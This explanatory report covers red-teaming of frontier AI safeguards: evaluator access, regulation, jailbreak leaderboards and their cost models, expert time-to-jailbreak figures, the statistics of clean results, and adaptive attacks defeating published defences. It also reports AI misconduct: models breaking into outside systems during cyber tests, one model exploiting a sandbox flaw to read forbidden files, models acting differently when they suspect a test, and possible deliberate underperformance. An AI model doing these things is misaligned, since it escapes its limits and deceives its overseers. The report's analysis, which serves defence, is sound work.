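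Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete and lets them fine-tune the model. Evaluators also need time and information, for example about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results.

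Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got only black-box access and limited information that they couldn't verify. They typically had days rather than weeks for testing. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some other evaluations last more than 20 working days.

Evaluators are more likely to miss something in a short test. They have less time to design tests for the particular model, fix errors in their software or repeat a surprising result. If they have to use the ordinary commercial service, limits on requests may leave them with too little data for a statistically reliable answer. Testing safeguards also takes time because an adaptive attack takes many rounds.

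Terms such as "grey-box" can mislead. OpenAI uses it to describe its four firms' access because they learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. That feedback wouldn't meet Charnock and colleagues' definition, since it reveals nothing about the inside of the model. The government testers who saw Anthropic's classifier scores and design documents had considerably more information. A developer that wants readers to judge a test should list what the testers could see rather than rely on a label.

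Developers have reasons to limit access. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and inspect its classifiers learn how to get past them, and that knowledge could leak. They may also be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from its next-word probabilities. Supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that methods from other industries could address most of these concerns, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, secure rooms for reading documents and a single staff member to coordinate the visit.

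Another risk became apparent in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Because these incidents happened in third parties' test environments, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* asks outside testers to commit to certain good practices if they work with unreleased models that have weaker cyber protections. In a separate incident, which Anthropic rated low in severity, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Evaluators who want an unguarded model will now probably have to show that they can contain it, which will be harder for small organisations.

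### What laws and agreements require

The most direct requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those who follow it have to make their safeguards sufficiently robust to attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They also have to get independent outside evaluations, with exceptions, for instance when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the code.

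The code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but leaves the word largely undefined. It mentions three possible standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a concrete meaning for each:

| Standard in the EU code | Proposed access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
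| State of the art | Grey-box, substantial information | Large jumps in ability |
| More innovative | White-box, comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

OpenAI describes Astra as a significant step up in cyber ability, so under this proposal Astra's evaluators would need at least grey-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it. The proposal isn't binding, and it says its standards are likely to change over time.

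California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether their safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't set a minimum number of testers or hours, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets both the Californian and the European rules.

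New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like the Californian law, the act lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published commitments, but doesn't specify how thorough red-teaming must be.

Agreements with government institutes can allow more detailed technical testing, but they depend on the developer's consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the American institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. This kind of arrangement let government testers find weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers that a law requiring only a summary of the developer's own tests would not have uncovered.

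### Is it security theatre?

In 2024, Michael Feffer and four colleagues published *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a review of industry exercises and research papers. They found that people used "red-teaming" for activities with different and often vague purposes. The exercises also differed in which part of the system they targeted, who carried them out, with what resources, and how the organisers used the results. They accepted that red-teaming could be valuable and that companies might be using it well in private. But they argued that presenting such a loosely defined activity as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

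The 2026 disclosures address part of this criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI specify the kinds of harm they tested for, and OpenAI distinguishes attacks on Astra alone from attacks on the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic names its contractors and describes the attempts that came closest to succeeding. It reports, for example, that ten candidate breaks depended on splitting up a task, so readers can argue about whether those should count, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had said only that its red-teaming was extensive.

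The weakest part is how test results affect release decisions. Neither company says, in describing its red-teaming, what result would have delayed the release. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can explain away almost any finding, even in good faith. This is the part of the 2024 criticism that still applies most clearly.

Developers give security as their main reason for withholding detail. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report on Astra because the full version contains information that could help attackers. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios secret, though it showed them to selected third parties for feedback and validation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions. California's law lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must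 describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the complete version for five years.

This is a convincing reason to withhold working jailbreaks, classifier designs and attack scenarios, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of hours spent testing, the names of the testers or the number of breaks they found. Attackers might infer from a very low figure that a safeguard has not been tested thoroughly, but Anthropic published Trajectory Labs' hours, requests and candidate breaks without revealing a usable technique. OpenAI could probably do the same for its four firms.

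Reputation probably matters too, since a company that reports its failures can look worse than one that keeps quiet. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors led to a headline about 133 million unfiltered chats. But the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was somewhat reassured by the company's openness, although he found some of the new information alarming. Anthropic had revealed much that it didn't have to, and he was reassured on the condition that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers of a redacted report can't check that, so someone independent of the company has to see the complete version.

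## How well do today's safeguards hold when outsiders attack them?

Few people outside a company can read its internal test reports, but anyone with an account can attack its public models, and several groups now do so systematically and publish the results. In the most detailed comparison of 2026, two leading models resisted every attack in a large fixed set, while hundreds succeeded against two others. Government experts who invented new attacks still broke well-defended models, sometimes within a working day.

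### The same attacks on four companies' models

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from xAI (now SpaceXAI). For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, it collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by embedding it in a fictional document. The others strengthen the request, disguise it or follow up on the model's first reply. The building blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks.

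FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked the combinations for the other 500 without tailoring them to any particular model. All the attacks were static, although some included a scripted second message.

FAR.AI tested the attacks on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half were simpler and openly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI worked in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

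| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per jailbreak found at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Modelled cost of finding one, outside biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

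Expertise made a large difference. About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. Somebody with this red-teamer's experience would need very few attempts to find a universal attack. But the expert's attacks mostly did best where the random ones did. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, the two success rates had a correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use an inexpensive automated search to learn a good deal about where an expert would get through.

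Grok 4.5 sometimes answered even without a jailbreak. When FAR.AI asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without disguising it, Grok answered 15 of them at least once. The other three models together answered two.

The same check shows which requests each company's service blocked before the model could answer. Fable 5's service blocked all of them. Gemini's blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost nothing else, and random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in every domain except biology. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked over 80% of the biology and cyber requests but less than 20% of those in the other domains. Sol withstood the attacks in those domains too, so the model's own refusals or later checks on its answers must have stopped many of them.

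FAR.AI used software to score the answers. Five staff members checked its scoring of 600 attempts and found that it had counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In biology, it missed a third of the real successes, which makes the zeros there weaker evidence than they appear. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score 67% and fall short of the cut-off. The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, because ten expert-guided attacks did meet the cut-off in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

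Scoring errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol. The staff's sample included 200 attempts on two earlier models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and contained no successful jailbreak.

### How to read a price of $58

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 for Grok and about $5,000 for Gemini. These averages are a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. The calculation also treats ten variations on one trick as ten separate jailbreaks.

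In an appendix, FAR.AI therefore models an attacker who wants a single reliable jailbreak. The attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on eight requests. Candidates that work on at least half go on to a longer test, which brings the total to 103 requests. That is the number needed to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is then

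cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test, N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R, which corrects for near-duplicates, equals 1 if the successful attacks are all different and grows as they become more alike. Suppose an attempt costs five cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test and one in twenty passes both. The attacker then needs an average of 20 candidates and 17.5 attempts per candidate, or 350 attempts, which cost $17.50 before correcting for near-duplicates.

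When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula has no finite answer. FAR.AI then uses the statistical "rule of three". If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. FAR.AI therefore sets W to about three and gets a lower bound of $14,200.

This bound applies to the average cost of a random search through FAR.AI's own pool of attacks. A lucky attacker could succeed sooner, and the bound doesn't cover other methods. It is the same $14,200 wherever the search found no working attack, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol, or whether either has better biological safeguards than Grok.

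FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, compares a cost of $58 for attacking Grok 4.5 with more than $14,000 for the two strongest models, but the first figure is a simple average and the second is a modelled bound. Using modelled estimates for both, the gap is about 70-fold to 140-fold outside biology, which is still very large. The announcement's $24 figure for Grok in the cyber domain is also a simple average, and the modelled cost is $206. The announcement also says the $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain. The full report doesn't support this, since random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the jailbreaks it did find worked in only one domain.

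These figures cover only the developer's charges for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building the toolkit, any accounts the attacker loses, and the knowledge needed to tell whether an answer is correct. FAR.AI itself didn't check whether the answers were correct. An attacker with the expert's experience would pay less. The cost also depends on how the attacker searches: without the short test, the modelled cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, again outside biology. But Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting that FAR.AI tried, so the order is much more reliable than the amounts.

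FAR.AI also set a pass mark for the test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on layered defences that other developers already run, so a model that falls short lacks protection that was available. Passing is much weaker evidence about a model's safeguards, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI considered too expensive to run across thousands of combinations.

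### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses adaptive attacks, and its red team measures safeguards by how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

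| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes, older model | Over 7 hours, newer model |
| Recent models from two developers (biology) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes, other harms | 5 hours, biology |
| Open and closed weights | 20 minutes, open | 5 hours, closed |

The times in the first row measure different kinds of work. An attack that was already public got the older model to comply with 98% of the harmful requests. For the newer model, the team had to invent a complex attack, which worked on 89%. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop something similar.

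Xander Davies, who presented these figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, called time "a pretty rough metric". The time needed to break a safeguard depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Davies also said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. A safeguard that took the team seven hours to break in late 2025 may therefore be stronger than one that would have taken them seven hours a year earlier.

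These differences mostly reflect how much each company has invested in its defences, and where. AISI found that models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. It had once thought it plausible that more intelligent models would recognise an attack and refuse. But greater ability can also help the attacker, who may be able to communicate with the main model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Biology may be easier to defend than other domains because fewer of the requests that a strict filter blocks have a legitimate purpose.

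Open-weight models are a harder case, partly because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

AISI had not listed a second Trends Report by late November 2026, but its tests of individual models give some later figures. In spring 2026 its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks the model carries out by itself over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check how well the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured.

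A year earlier, ten minutes had been enough to break the safeguards for some requests outside biology. The two times come from different models and mixes of requests, so they aren't strictly comparable. But six hours suggests that OpenAI's cyber safeguards had become roughly as hard to break as good biological safeguards were in 2025.

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cited OpenAI's system card.

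FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol within days of the system card's publication and found no universal jailbreak. This is compatible with AISI's result, because AISI's experts could develop new attacks and had extensive grey-box access, while FAR.AI sent fixed prompts through the ordinary commercial service. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the weaknesses AISI found. A criminal who copies methods from a forum would probably get results closer to FAR.AI's, while a patient specialist would probably get results closer to AISI's, though without the grey-box access.

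### Results for newer models

All four companies have released stronger models since FAR.AI's July test. Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests of some of these models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As of early December 2026, it had tested 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, using jailbreaks of one or several messages. Each model's score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

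| | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attackers can try again after a failure, so their chance of eventually succeeding is higher than these percentages. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.9% chance of getting biological help, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. For Gemini 4 Neon, 11 attempts would be enough. Real attempts aren't independent, because a safeguard that stops one version of an idea will often stop similar versions, so the true number of attempts needed is probably higher. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its own tests, run without the production classifiers. It reports how often a model gets through a whole series of attempts without once giving harmful help, for series of different lengths.

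A single success is also much less useful than a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on one request in thirty counts in Gray Swan's score but would almost certainly fail FAR.AI's first round. Gray Swan's results therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each model had received an equal share of the messages, even a 0.3% rate would have meant more than 600 harmful answers. The rates don't show how serious the harmful answers were.

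On 1 December, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a broader measure, the Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer similar harmless ones. Only one of the five was designed specifically to test whether refusals withstand common jailbreak techniques. The first version covers cyberattacks, weapons, self-harm and child safety. Refusals count for more than helpful answers in the overall score, but a model that refused everything would still score badly.

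FAR.AI's ranking doesn't penalize companies for blocking harmless requests. Fable 5's service blocked every undisguised harmful request, but FAR.AI didn't measure how many harmless ones it would also have blocked. A company could do well in FAR.AI's test with a filter so strict that biologists couldn't use the product. The Safety Index should expose this, although good results in other domains can mask a serious weakness in one domain when the scores are combined.

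### Why the rankings disagree

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's, but by very different margins. In FAR.AI's modelled costs, GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 24 times as expensive to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro outside biology. In Gray Swan's biological test, attempts succeeded only about twice as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. Google may have improved its safeguards between the two models. The two measures would also show different gaps for the same pair of models, because counting a jailbreak as universal only above a 75% cut-off turns a moderate difference in success rates into hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one model and none for the other.

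Other rankings differ more sharply. Grok 4.7 ranks third, behind two Claude models, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, while its predecessor Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's test. xAI may have strengthened its safeguards since, but F5 also measures security differently, so its ranking doesn't show whether Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test.

The way testers treat blocked requests can also change a score. One part of the Safety Index is adapted from FORTRESS, a test from the data company Scale AI. On its own FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a model the best possible harm score when the developer's filter blocks a harmful request, but doesn't count it as a refusal when the filter blocks a harmless one. Under that rule, an overcautious filter improves a model's harm score without worsening its refusal score.

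Open-weight models raise a similar problem. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with the developer's filters in place, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. This fairly measures what a determined attacker would face. But if a company adds classifiers to a product that uses an open-weight model, its customers will face stronger safeguards than the score suggests.

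Finally, a fixed set of attacks works best against the models used to develop it. OpenAI warns of this bias in its own results, where GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a set of jailbreaks that OpenAI's attacking programs had designed to defeat earlier GPT models. FAR.AI avoided the most obvious form of this bias by not tailoring its expert's attacks to any one model.

### If the attacker can change models

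Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can open an account with another company. FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the combined safety of these systems depends heavily on the weakest one an attacker can reach. For example, if both Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could give the help an attacker wants, raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $100,000 would make no difference, because the attacker can get the same help from Gemini for a few hundred dollars.

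This reasoning holds only for tasks that the weaker model can do. If Fable 5 alone could find a certain kind of software flaw, an attacker who needed that ability would have to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, even if other models' safeguards were easy to defeat. Strong safeguards are therefore most valuable on the most capable model, for as long as it keeps its lead.

Closed models may not stay ahead of open-weight models for long. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use it and avoid the leading company's classifiers. AISI still sees value in the delay because it gives defenders time to use the new ability themselves, for instance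 to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Changing models also has drawbacks for the attacker. Each failed attempt gives a company another chance to notice and close the account, and the attacker may give up or settle for something less harmful. Switching might not help much in biology, because all four services in FAR.AI's test blocked most of the undisguised requests in that domain, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The large differences between developers were in the other domains, especially cyber, where Gemini's and Grok's services blocked none of the undisguised requests.

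When several models share an ability, improving the weakest safeguards would therefore do more good than strengthening the best ones. Anthropic and OpenAI can't improve a competitor's safeguards, but FAR.AI suggests that governments could encourage such improvements by requiring any AI sold to public bodies to meet the Minimal Standard.

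## What does it prove when red-teamers find nothing?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's four outside firms reported none for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. Such results can mean that the safeguards are strong or that the tests were too weak to find their flaws. Statistics can help tell which, but only if the testers know what counts as one attempt and how often their attacks would get past a bad safeguard.

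### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets past a safeguard. The chance that none of n independent attempts gets past it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, for example, 100 attempts will all fail about 37% of the time, so 100 clean attempts are quite compatible with a 1% failure rate. To find an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

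(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the "rule of three" that FAR.AI used for its lower bound on cost. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who may never have seen a particular disaster only because they haven't operated often enough. The rule works well when n is above 30.

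*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI models. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model answers none of them, its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. A service that received a million similar requests could still give up to 5,700 harmful answers.

The actual failure rate may be far lower than the upper limit, so the limit shouldn't be read as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that using such limits in later decisions to be cautious can backfire, and recommends combining the test result with whatever else is known. A developer that took 0.57% as its classifier's actual failure rate might spend money on it that would have done more good elsewhere.

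### How far a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur compares two hypotheses. If the safeguard is weak, each attempt succeeds with probability p_u. If it is strong, each attempt succeeds with the lower probability p_s. After n clean attempts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n

Λ is the chance of a clean result from a weak safeguard divided by the chance of one from a strong safeguard. After a clean result, the odds that the safeguard is weak are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

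Suppose a weak safeguard fails on 0.1% of prompts and a strong one on 0.05%. If red-teamers try 520 prompts and find no failures, the likelihood ratio Λ (weak to strong) is 0.77, which is almost no evidence that the safeguard is strong. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of a weak safeguard at about 44%. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5% instead, 458 prompts without a failure bring Λ down to 0.1, and the same person would go from 50% to about 9%.

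The table gives Kaur's figures for four failure rates, each time assuming that a strong safeguard fails half as often as a weak one.

| Failure rate of a weak safeguard | Chance that it passes 520 prompts anyway | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
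| 0.001% | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Existing tests are therefore large enough to find common failures but far too small to find rare ones. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, even a perfect score can't halve the odds when the failure rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of misuse is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates well. But if one kind is, a larger set of prompts won't help, and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

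What a single failure implies also depends on the failure rates being compared. A weak safeguard that fails on 1% of prompts should let through about five of the 520, so one failure favours the strong hypothesis. If the weak safeguard fails on only 0.1%, one failure favours the weak hypothesis, but only by a factor of 1.54. By contrast, a universal jailbreak that testers can reproduce proves that the safeguard can be broken, whatever the rates, though no number of clean prompts can prove it unbreakable.

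### Why one campaign can outweigh thousands of prompts

The same analysis works for a campaign, in which an expert or a program runs an adaptive attack until the attack succeeds or is abandoned. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks a weak safeguard and q₀ the chance that it breaks a strong one. Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the safeguard is weak by (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

In Kaur's example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the safeguard is weak to a ninth of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.9). With fixed prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time against a weak safeguard and 0.05% against a strong one, the same change would take about 4,400 clean results. The campaign is far more informative because it would very probably have broken a weak safeguard but probably not a strong one.

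A high success rate against weak systems isn't enough to make a failed campaign informative, however. If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 0.67, and five failed campaigns together are less informative than one in the previous example. If both rates are 0.9, a failed campaign is no evidence. An attack success rate measured on weak systems gives q₁ but not q₀, so it can't show which of these situations applies.

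A successful attack can also be weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that the safeguard is weak by q₁ ÷ q₀, which is 9 in the first example but only 1.06 when q₀ is 0.85. The UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested by December 2025, so breaking another one is weak evidence about that system. The time its experts need to break a system distinguishes strong safeguards from weak ones much better.

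Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a system the testers already know to be weak. Kaur found that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. For safeguards, a developer could plant a flaw in a copy of its classifiers and check whether the red team finds it. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a safeguard already known to be strong.

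### Counting attempts that depend on each other

These formulas assume independent attempts. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt rather than 100. Kaur considers counting each message separately the most likely way for a developer to misuse the framework in its own favour. A second independent attempt would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over.

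The result can depend heavily on what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, had eight runs of up to 400 calls each. If all eight failed, counting every call would give up to 3,200 failures and a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on the chance that a call succeeds. Counting runs would give eight failures and an exact 95% upper limit of 31% on the chance that a run succeeds.

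Fixed prompts are rarely independent either, because many are often variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts that share a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

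The prompts also have to resemble what the safeguard will face. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Those queries came from ordinary users. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so we don't know how well these tests represent attackers.

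### Defences that passed weaker tests

An attacker who knows about a defence will look for whatever the test left out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

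Some of the defences added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, and others used separate detectors or hidden checks. Two of the instruction-based defences had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For one defence based on training, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four detectors still failed 71% of the time.

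In Kaur's terms, the fixed attacks had a q₁ close to zero. They seldom got past even a weak defence, so withstanding them was almost no evidence that a defence was strong.

Automated adaptive attacks missed some weaknesses too. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. A developer that relies on automated red-teaming can therefore find no successful attack where people would have found one.

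The study doesn't show that commercial safeguards would be as easy to break. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and sometimes a detector's confidence scores, and evaluated each defence separately, without account checks or monitoring. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

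### Models that recognise a test

A clean result could also be misleading because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Many models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older ones.

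Conventional tests are especially easy to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

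It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that answer requests and control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one case a model suspected a test and carried out the hazardous action anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their actions. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

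The danger is probably greatest for safeguards that depend on the main model's own refusals. If the model refuses more readily during a test, the safeguard will look stronger than it is. A small classifier that only labels text is less likely to behave strategically, though it can still do worse on real traffic that differs from the test. A model that recognizes a capability test could also deliberately underperform, which would make the possible uplift look smaller than it is.

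### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to argue that a new safeguard is better than an old one or that their model is safer than a competitor's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such comparisons. The rates must measure the same kind of thing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure it accurately (measurement validity).

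Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear failure of coherence in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For each harmful request, the comparison used the most promising of 392 answers generated with the first method, but only a single answer generated with the second. Repetition alone can explain a large gap. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the older model Llama 2 7B harmful requests without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

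*The Great Pretender* (2026) highlights the opposite rule, under which an attack counts only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but all five succeed only 3% of the time. The stricter rule better reflects what an attacker needs when seeking help with many steps.

Errors in scoring can create a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

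reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

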